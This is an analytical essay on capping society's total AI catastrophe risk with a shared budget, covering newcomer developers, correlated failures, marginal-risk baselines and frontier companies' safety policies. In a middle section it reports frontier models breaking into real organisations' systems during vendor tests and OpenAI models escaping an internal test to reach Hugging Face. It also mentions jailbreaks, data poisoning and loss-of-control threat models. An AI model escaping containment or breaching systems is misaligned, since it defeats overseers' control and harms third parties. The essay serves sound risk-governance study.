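# New developers, open-weight releases and a fixed limit on society's total AI risk

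## What a fixed risk budget for AI is

A risk budget for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed limit on the total probability, across all AI developers, of a defined catastrophe within a stated period. The catastrophe could be, for example, a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help or an AI system escaping human control. A public authority would decide in advance how high a probability society will accept, and developers would have to keep their combined risk within that limit. No government appears to have adopted such a budget for AI, and the idea is still only a rough proposal.

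A fixed risk budget is awkward because the number of developers keeps changing. A small group of frontier developers, meaning organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability, makes most of the relevant decisions, but new companies try to join them. Some developers also publish a model's trained parameters (an open-weight release), so anyone can download, run and modify it. If the limit stays fixed while new developers and open-weight releases add risk, some developers have to reduce the risk they create.

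### Risk, thresholds and shares

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In the paper's example, releasing a system might raise by 0.01% the chance that someone with bad intentions follows its instructions and obtains a biological weapon, and the company would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

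A risk budget is a risk threshold that covers everyone's combined risk. Once the catastrophe is specified, its severity is fixed, so the budget can be stated as a single percentage, the probability of that catastrophe. A share is the part of the budget that one developer may use.

Regulators and companies mostly set limits on compute or capabilities rather than on risk. A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model, and a capability threshold applies to what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues treat both as proxies that are easier to measure than risk but further from what people care about. They also suit a budget poorly because they don't add up. A regulator can combine two models' probabilities of causing the same catastrophe and compare the result with a ceiling, but can't combine the virology skills of two models that each fall just short of a dangerous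 level. So anyone who wants to cap total risk has to work in probabilities, however rough.

### Per model, per company, in total

Suppose a lift can carry 400 kg, and a sign inside forbids any passenger who weighs more than 100 kg. Four passengers who obey the sign can't overload the lift, but eight can. Similarly, a limit on each AI model or company doesn't limit the total risk, which can grow as more models or companies are added.

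Here is an example with illustrative numbers. Society accepts a 1% chance a year of the defined catastrophe. There are four developers with equal shares, and they fail independently of one another. If each has a yearly probability *s* of causing the catastrophe, the chance that a given developer causes none is 1 − *s*, and the chance that all four cause none is (1 − *s*)^4. The total risk is whatever remains:

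1 − (1 − *s*)^4 = 1%

This gives an *s* of about 0.251%, or roughly a quarter of a percent each.

Dividing 1% by four gives 0.25%, which is almost the same. The small difference arises because adding probabilities counts twice any year in which two developers both cause the catastrophe. Such years are very rare when the shares are this small, with a chance of 0.25% of 0.25%, or one in 160,000, for any given pair. Four shares of exactly 0.25% therefore produce a total of 0.996% instead of 1%. Adding never understates the chance that at least one developer causes the catastrophe, even if one flaw could make several fail together, so shares set this way keep the total within 1%. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the probabilities grow. Four independent developers at 10% each produce a total of 34%, while addition gives 40%.

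The table compares three rules. It assumes that every model or company sits exactly at its limit and that all failures are independent.

| Where the limit applies (illustrative) | 4 developers, 1 model each | 4 developers, 5 models each | 8 developers, 5 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% a year per model | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.25% a year per company | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% a year on the total | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

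Every developer in the table follows the rules. The company limit restrains total risk better than the model limit because a company must count all its models together, but the total still doubles when the number of companies doubles. Only the limit in the bottom row keeps the total fixed, because it would require eight developers to keep their risk to about 0.125% each, by whatever method the authority chose.

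Older industries mostly limit the risk from each unit or hour of operation, so total risk grows as the industry does. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight-hours. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four other high-risk sectors, reports that US nuclear operators must keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A country with 50 reactors exactly at that limit should expect core damage about once in 200 years, and a country with 200 such reactors about once in 50 years. Limits of this kind are arguably tolerable where a single failure is terrible but survivable and new units take years to build, but they are a poor fit for a catastrophe that a society cannot allow to happen even once.

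### What exists for AI so far

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Those promises apply to each company separately. The closest thing to a budget in the AI literature comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They hold that regulators should in principle set this level through a democratically legitimate process.

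In their example, though, the budget belongs to a single developer. The developer may "spend" a certain quantity of risk, which it divides among capabilities. If it wants a model that is better at coding, it might put more of its budget towards the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and less towards other risks.

Their framework also explains how a developer could apply such a number. The developer translates its tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for a measurable sign of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. In a fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark must have a specified level of security, to keep the yearly risk of a given economic loss below 1%. Each combination of tolerance and capability level requires a minimum strength of safeguards, so a developer with a smaller share of the risk budget has to protect its models better or keep them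 less capable. If it can do neither, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development. They add that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, which leaves capability as the main thing a developer can adjust.

Their society-wide definition is easy to confuse with the single-developer budget. For example, one of their sample tolerances is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is a risk budget if it covers every language model in the world, but if four independent developers each adopt it for their own models, it permits the 34% chance given above.

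This ambiguity does not yet matter for actual company policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. The OpenAI policy they reviewed defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Without probabilities, nobody can add up the risks that the twelve policies permit and say whether the total is 1% a year or 30%.

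Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly find that developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time. Criteria for accepting the combined risks of one system, such as its biological and cyber risks, are "often absent or left implicit". Adding up risk across several developers is a further step, and they list how to measure the accumulation of risk across the whole ecosystem as a separate open problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but individual developers apply them.

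### Rocket launches and re-entries

American regulators have already written a "risk budget" into a rule for rocket launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, measures danger to the public in expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would harm if it were repeated many times. Launches of expendable rockets used to face three separate limits, for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged them into a single limit of 100 per million.

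On paper this changed little, since the three old limits of 30 in a million added up to 90. But the merged limit requires an operator to add up the risks from its hazards, much as replacing company limits with a total would require adding up the risks from all companies. The agency also stated the limit to one significant figure, because the calculations are too uncertain for more. A launch at 149 in a million therefore rounds down to the limit of 100 and needs no waiver, even though its risk is about two thirds above the old combined figure.

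The same rule gave launch and re-entry separate risk budgets, replacing a single limit that had covered both phases of a re-entry vehicle's mission. Sierra Nevada, a space company, wanted the same split for suborbital flights. The FAA declined, reasoning that nothing intervenes between a suborbital launch and the return to earth. How a regulator defines a single event determines how much risk the public bears. An AI regulator that set limits per model would face a similar question every time a company updated a model and had to say whether the result was a new one.

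Each budget applied to a single launch or reentry, not to the industry as a whole. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 435.35* (2016), as amended by the 2016 rule, applied the limit to "each proposed reentry". Ten launches a year at the launch limit would mean 0.001 expected casualties a year, and a thousand would mean 0.1, or one casualty every ten years on average. A new launch company therefore increased the public's total exposure without reducing the risk allowed to existing companies.

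The budgets also left out some risks. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, pointed out that a vehicle that failed its health check in orbit and later fell back uncontrolled would count against neither budget. The FAA agreed that it did not regulate this risk, because its statute covers only purposeful re-entries. An authority can budget only for risks it has the power to count, and for AI that would exclude a good deal of risk, including the risk from models from other countries.

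### How fixed the ceiling should be

The main reason to fix the ceiling in advance is that companies, as Koessler and colleagues observe, have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. A company that has just spent a fortune on training a model will find reasons to accept the estimated danger, and some of them may be good. A number written down beforehand makes that argument harder to win. It also gives outsiders something to compare against if the company later loosens its standard, a point Stelling and colleagues make about explicit tolerances.

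The obvious objection to a fixed budget is that a limit set for four developers may be too strict if a fifth brings new benefits. The newcomer might sell a cheaper model or one that is much better at finding drugs. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify higher limits, and Behrens and Özcan find that governments commonly weigh a technology's benefits when they define acceptable risk in other industries. Maritime regulators have even calculated how much benefit to society outweighs one death, using company revenues in aviation as their measure. Revenue would leave out much of AI's benefit, since basic scientific advances may never add to any company's revenue.

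The objection is right about revising the ceiling, but it doesn't justify raising it each time a new developer arrives. Any increase should depend on the benefit the newcomer adds to what existing developers already provide. That benefit may be small if its model does roughly what theirs do, even if its customers like it a lot. A ceiling that rises by 0.25% with every entrant is the same as the per-company limit.

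The launch limits suggest a better way to revise a risk limit. The US Air Force had conducted over 5,000 launches under the old standard before it loosened it in 2010, and the FAA followed with a public proposal, a comment period and a new rule. Benefits played a part, because the FAA worried that the old limits obstructed commercial flights to the International Space Station, but the change came after long experience and applied to the whole industry. On this reading, "fixed" means that the limit does not change with the number of developers, though it can change with evidence about the technology as a whole. AI has no comparable record, which is a reason to be slower to raise the limit.

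Experts have not agreed on how strict such limits should be. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents mildly supported basing risk thresholds on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). A strict rule against releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.00, mainly because respondents distrusted the risk estimates. They leaned against a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and favored different thresholds for different harms (1.22). The survey asked about thresholds in general, so it is only indirect evidence on a shared budget, but it suggests separate budgets for, say, mass deaths and economic damage.

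Distrust of risk estimates is a more serious problem for a budget than the argument about benefits. Once the ceiling is firm, a company that wants more room has an incentive to produce a lower estimate of its own risk. Koessler and colleagues warn of this and recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Sharing the budget adds to the problem because each share shrinks as the number of developers grows, so risk has to be measured more finely. An inspector who cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk is unlikely to distinguish 0.125% from 0.25%.

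### A yearly allowance or a once-only total

In the example above, the 1% budget renews every year. If it is fully used each year, the chance that the catastrophe has happened at least once is 9.6% after ten years, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has to limit existential risk over all time, meaning the risk of catastrophes that would permanently destroy its long-term potential. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes such a catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period. To stay within a fixed total, the yearly risk therefore has to keep falling. For example, society could accept a risk of 0.5% in the first year, 0.25% in the second, and half the previous year's risk in each year after that, and the total would never exceed 1%.

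Which version makes sense depends on the catastrophe. A country can recover from a cyberattack that costs $500 million, so it can reasonably decide how often it will accept one. Extinction can happen only once, so a limit on its frequency makes no sense. Koessler and colleagues also note that a yearly window suits the business cycle, but building a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm from a model released this year could fall outside the period meant to cover it.

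The choice matters a great deal to newcomers. A yearly allowance renews every January, and the authority can divide it again among whichever developers are there. Under a once-only total, any risk that early developers have run permanently reduces what is left for later ones. In the halving example, a company that arrives after five years finds that only about 0.03% remains for it and everyone else to share from then on.

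## How much risk one more developer adds

How much a new developer adds to the total risk depends on how its risk relates to everyone else's. In the example of a 1% yearly budget, four developers at 0.25% each use up all of it. Suppose a fifth arrives whose systems, considered alone, also have a 0.25% chance a year of causing the catastrophe. The total might rise to 1.25%, but it might also rise more, rise less or stay at 1%. The figures for these five developers are illustrative throughout.

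### Independent risks

In the simplest case, each developer's failures have separate causes, such as an open server at one company and a botched training run at another. A fifth developer then raises the total risk to about 1.24%, or 1.25% by simple addition. That is about a quarter over the limit, so at least one developer has to reduce its risk.

This calculation assumes that the newcomer doesn't change the risk from the other four developers. If competition makes developers hurry, the newcomer also raises the others' risks, and the total rises by more than 0.25 points. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of AI providers and the firms that build on their models, more reassuringly finds that fees fall but investment in safety stays the same when another provider could enter the market. However, competition matters in that model only because it gives customers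 an alternative, so the result is weak evidence about companies that race to release first.

### Shared causes

A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that makes several developers' systems fail together. Suppose half of each developer's 0.25% comes from a single event of this kind, such as the discovery of a flaw in a training method they all use. The other half comes from the developer's own mistakes. The shared event has a probability of 0.125% however many developers it hits, so it counts only once:

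Four developers: 0.125% + 4 × 0.125% = 0.625%

Five developers: 0.125% + 5 × 0.125% = 0.75%

The fifth developer adds 0.125 points, half as much as before. If all the risk were shared, it would add nothing.

On these numbers, seven developers would fit within the 1% budget without any of them becoming safer. But the authority would be relying on its estimate of the overlap. If the seven turned out to fail independently, the total risk would be 1.74%.

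Shared flaws can also make each developer more dangerous. AI companies use several safety methods at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion, but if the methods always fail together, the chance is still 10% and nine of them are useless. Dung and Mai also compared seven real techniques for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its developers intend) with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share the same weaknesses. So a flaw common to the whole industry can reduce the risk a fifth developer adds while raising the 0.25% risk that every developer starts from.

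### How alike different companies' models are

Researchers have measured shared failures mostly on ordinary tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

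The pattern is similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If these leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average over *N* models is

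(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second, which therefore sets a floor. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at roughly half the variance of a single model. They also found that correlation rose with general capability, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The provider finding rests on only 21 pairs of models, so the much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that the provider does matter somewhat.

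These studies undermine the assumption that two models are independent just because different companies made them. But it would be a mistake to use that "half" in the risk budget, because it describes variation in trading decisions, which may have little to do with the chance of a catastrophe.

There are good reasons to expect overlap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that different models often share a basic architecture, training text from the same web archives and similar methods of learning from human feedback. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, adds several outside threats that could affect many developers at once. Someone could poison the data they all train on, or discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that works on every model.

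In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere in fields such as hiring and lending shuts out more people than using many. They also warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of total crop failure. For a risk budget, uniformity has an advantage, since five developers with the same flaw cause fewer separate catastrophes than five with different flaws. But it is a disadvantage when one company's model has to check another's. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated the less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

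### One testing company, four developers

A real common-cause failure came to light in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, an AI security company. In September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The four developers had disclosed the breaches separately, and they had looked unrelated. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding that left the test systems connected to the internet while its models had been told they were in a simulation.

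*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that four labs independently losing control of their models would be a matter of what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a matter of managing suppliers. The distinction also matters for the risk budget, because a fifth developer that hired the same vendor, Irregular, would have exposed itself to the same fault, while one that built its own test environment would have brought new faults. OpenAI also had a failure in its own testing. Its models escaped from an internal test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

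Still, one cause can do harm in many places. Google's model alone got into three companies' systems, so there might have been more victims if Irregular had had a fifth customer. If the budget defines a catastrophe by the amount of damage, one more developer exposed to a shared failure could make that failure catastrophic.

### Customers who switch

Now suppose that risk comes from what people do with AI models, and that the total amount of use is fixed. The four developers each have a quarter of the market. A fifth that is equally safe per use takes a fifth of the market, and the others' risk falls as their customers leave. Everyone ends up at 0.2%, and the total is still 1%. If the newcomer is only half as risky per use, the total falls:

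80% × 1% + 20% × 0.5% = 0.9%

Keeping this developer out would make society less safe. If it were twice as risky per use as the others, letting it in would instead raise society's total AI risk to 1.2%.

In practice, some of a newcomer's customers would otherwise have used AI less or not at all. A newcomer lowers total risk only if the fraction of its use that it takes from rivals is larger than the ratio of its risk per use to theirs. A developer with half its rivals' risk per use therefore has to take more than half its use from them. If its use equals 20% of the old market and only a quarter of that comes from rivals, the rivals' risk falls by 0.05 percentage points and the newcomer adds 0.10. Total risk rises from 1% to 1.05%, even though the newcomer is the safest developer in the market.

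The available evidence suggests that new models bring in a lot of new use. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models, from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, but use of rival models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without a visible drop in use of competitors' models. Popular apps used several companies' models at once, which makes it easier to add a new model without dropping an old one.

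This evidence is limited because Anthropic and Google were already at the frontier, so none of the three releases came from a new developer. OpenRouter's daily traffic also grew about fivefold during the period, so the releases may have attracted customers who would otherwise have gone to rivals, without reducing use of the rivals' models. The data exclude ChatGPT's own app, and AI use has changed a great deal since then.

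Market shares are even less help because they always add up to 100%, so a newcomer takes share from someone even if every rival's use is growing. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), the arrival of a seventh model reduced the shares of middle- and lower-ranked rivals, which doesn't show that people used those rivals less. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) shows in simulations that very different individual behaviour can produce the same overall pattern of use. Some people switch, some use both products and some give up on one. To tell these apart, an authority would need to follow individual users before and after the new developer arrived.

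### Systems that are dangerous together

Someone with access to two AI systems can sometimes cause harm that neither system would enable alone. For example, a very capable model might refuse to help with a weapon but solve technical problems that look innocent. A weaker model with no safeguards might be able to break the weapon project into such problems and combine the answers.

Suppose each pair of developers adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in this way. A fifth developer forms four new pairs, so it adds 0.04 percentage points on top of its own 0.25. It would add that 0.04 even if it were safe alone, and a tenth developer would add nine pairs. Adding up individual shares is cautious when developers have flaws in common, but here it understates the total because it leaves out the risk from pairs. Testing each company's models separately won't reveal that risk, and it's not clear whose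 share should cover it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds similar ideas in definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. Several of these definitions describe harm that exceeds the sum of its parts, or interactions that nobody could predict from the components. Ross and colleagues produced a small example in a simulated market, where adding AI traders usually moved prices closer to true value. But when every AI trader received the same false commentary, the pricing error in a market of only AI traders was five to seven times the baseline. An extra trader could therefore make the market better or worse, depending on the commentary the others received. Each simulation mixed copies of one model with random traders, so the results don't show how different companies' models would interact.

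### When the risk is already enormous

The example so far involves small probabilities, but some people think AI is far more dangerous. Imagine that several developers are trying to build an AI capable of killing everyone. Each is 80% likely to get there, independently of the others, and each has only a 10% chance of having aligned its system by then. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome. An aligned system stops dangerous ones from following, and a misaligned one causes the catastrophe. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is

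(1 − 0.2^*n*) × 90%

| Developers (illustrative) | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

The third developer appears to add very little risk compared with the first. With two developers already at work, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them builds the system, so the third can change whether it gets built only in the remaining 4% of cases. It succeeds in 80% of those cases, and its system is misaligned in 90% of those successes, so it adds 2.88 percentage points of risk. The increase is small because the risk is already saturated, meaning it has little room left to rise.

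The third developer could truthfully say that its departure would lower the risk by less than three points, but so could each of the other two. Measured this way, their contributions add up to only 8.64 of the 89.28 points. More than 80 points are not attributed to any developer, even though these three create all of the risk and it would be zero if they all stopped. This problem hardly arises when the risks are small and independent, because four developers who each add about 0.25 points account for nearly all of the 1% total.

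A regulator that approved newcomers because each added little would therefore approve more and more of them as total risk rose. Companies already make a similar argument when they use rivals' models as their baseline. If society's risk budget is 1%, the first developer in the table already far exceeds it, and society remains over the limit however little the third adds.

The same model also gives a reason to let some newcomers in. If the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system, and all three were equally likely to get there first, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 86.4% to about 76%. This is a real benefit, though a 76% risk is still terrible. The benefit also depends on the newcomer being five times as likely as its rivals to succeed at alignment. Every new company has reason to claim this, and nobody knows how to check it.

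### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse mostly resembles the case of customers who switch, since an attacker may need only one good model, but attackers may choose a model for its weak safeguards. Suppose four developers' safeguards each stop 99 out of 100 attackers, and a fifth developer's safeguards stop only 90. If the attackers find out and switch, 10 out of 100 succeed instead of 1. This can happen even if the fifth developer has only 2% of the ordinary market, so for misuse the weakest safeguards matter more than market share. Attackers can also combine models or try each in turn, in which case every new developer gives them another chance.

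Accidents inside a company are closer to independent risks, because each developer trains and tests its own models. Their likelihood also needn't rise with a developer's market share. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened while researchers were testing models with deliberately relaxed safeguards. A developer with no customers could have the same kind of accident. Some accidents are less independent because developers share suppliers, as in the Irregular case.

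If Dung and Mai are right about alignment techniques, loss of control is largely a common-cause risk. A fifth developer with an original approach to alignment could then use up more of the budget than an imitator with the same individual risk, because fewer of its failures would overlap with the others'. The original approach would be worth the extra risk only if it made that developer safer or helped make the others safer.

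A lower risk in one category can also mean a higher risk in another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that catastrophic misuse might be more likely if an AI takeover turns out to be unrealistic. An AI that reliably does what it is told is more useful to a malicious owner, so a developer that solves the control problem may replace some of its takeover risk with misuse risk.

### What nobody can estimate yet

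*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. Spread evenly over five years, a 10% chance is about 2.1% a year, so a single type of risk would use twice the example's whole budget. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. These figures are expert judgements, and they don't show how much of the risk comes from each developer or how it would change if another one arrived.

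To work out how much risk one more developer adds, an authority would need to know each developer's own probability of causing the catastrophe and how much of that probability the developers have in common. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate this overlap, and the mistakes that developers' models share on exams and forecasts are only a rough guide to it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which models groups of AI agents built on the same underlying model, treats estimating such risks from real deployments as an unsolved problem and uses made-up numbers instead.

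Nobody knows how much of the dangerous use of a newcomer's models would otherwise have happened on rivals' models, and how much would become possible for the first time. OpenRouter can count tokens (the chunks of text that models process), but most come from ordinary customers, and the few people planning an attack may behave quite differently. Dangerous combinations are even harder to assess, because someone has to think of a combination before anyone can test it.

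Even if the authority knew each developer's individual risk exactly, it couldn't tell how much risk a newcomer would add. In the examples above, an equally safe fifth developer adds anything from nothing to 0.29 points. The authority could count every newcomer's full individual risk towards the limit, and count less only where overlap or switching is proven. That would usually keep total risk within the limit, but it wouldn't guard against dangerous combinations, and it would sometimes penalise a safer company for risk that it was taking away from its rivals.

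## Judging a new model by what rivals have already released

AI companies often estimate a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds over a stated baseline, instead of its total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as generally sensible. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability reliably, but a comparison can still be useful. If a model helps novices with a dangerous experiment no more than a search engine does, its developer can conclude that it adds little to the risk of an engineered pandemic, without knowing how large that risk is.

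### The choice of baseline

A company can compare its model with human performance, the models available at an earlier date, its own previous model or a competitor's. The result depends heavily on which comparison it picks. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic depends only on the best AI model that attackers can get, and a new model would bring that chance to 0.50%.

| Baseline (illustrative) | Yearly risk at the baseline | Added by the new model |
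|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.40 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 0.15% | 0.35 points |
| The company's previous model | 0.30% | 0.20 points |
| A rival's latest model | 0.45% | 0.05 points |

All four answers are correct, but a risk budget covers all the risk from AI, so it has to be measured against a world without AI. Against that baseline, AI uses 0.40 of the one percentage point of risk that society accepts. A company that wants to release the model has an incentive to quote 0.05 instead.

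Marginal risk figures still give the right total if somebody adds them up. AI risk rose by 0.05 points with the models of 2023, then by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.40. An authority could therefore use marginal risk to enforce a fixed limit, as long as it kept a running total and refused any release that would exceed the limit. A company that compares its model only with a rival's latest one keeps no such total, and each release becomes the baseline for the next company's comparison.

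A competitor baseline can conflict with a fixed budget. In the running example of a 1% budget, suppose one developer releases a model that carries a 0.6% yearly risk, and a second developer has an equally dangerous model ready. The budget has only 0.4% left, so the second developer has to make its model safer or wait. A competitor baseline would let it release the model as is, because the model is no more dangerous than the one already available. If the two risks are independent, the total would then be about 1.2%.

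A reckless firm therefore reduces the risk its rivals are allowed under a fixed budget but increases it under a competitor baseline. The two rules give the same result in this example only if the models' risks overlap almost completely, perhaps because the same attackers would use either model and gain nothing from having both.

### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these references are vague. Amazon, for example, compares its models with publicly available research and "existing tools", which might not include other companies' models. Microsoft explicitly mentions open-weight models.

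OpenAI has the most explicit rule. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk for cases where another developer builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, but only if it rigorously confirms the rival's conduct, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

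Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so whenever a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic repeated its main promise, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without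 measures that kept the risk acceptable.

In February 2026 Anthropic reversed its default for safeguards on future models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower the safeguards already in place.

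Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to explain decisions that rely on marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must report what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. These rules make the reasoning visible but don't limit the industry's total risk.

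One of the policy's promises also gets harder to trigger as the industry grows. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, until its safeguards match its competitors'. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, so a single careless newcomer with one would release Anthropic from it. If each rival independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them met it would be 73% with three rivals and 35% with ten. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

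Google DeepMind, by contrast, dropped a line from its framework in September 2025. The February version had made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Under the September version, Google could still apply weaker security to a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Google also argued there that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field uses them.

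Meta's February 2025 framework defines a model's danger partly by what other models can do. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, the test would place two models that could each enable the same attack below the threshold, because neither would be necessary. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

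Other companies use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and consider rivals only when deciding how well to protect it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes two such baselines for biological weapons. OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release doesn't change which models count as dangerous, but it can still lead the company to decide that a dangerous model needs less protection.

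The European Union's code of practice partly allows comparisons with rivals' models. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies consider what open models are available when deciding how much security their own models need against theft. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. They find it less clear whether a company can use the same argument to weaken safety measures, such as those that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. The code also requires companies to define risk tiers by what a model can do. Companies may add other measures, but a tier based only on capability doesn't change when a rival releases a model recklessly.

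### The case for looking at rivals

The argument for a competitor baseline is that one firm's costly safeguards may not make the world any safer. In the earlier example of misuse, suppose every attacker switches to the fifth developer, which has the weakest safeguards. The other four could improve theirs from stopping 99 out of 100 attackers to stopping 999 out of 1,000 without preventing any attacks. They might do more good by spending the money on safety research that all five could use.

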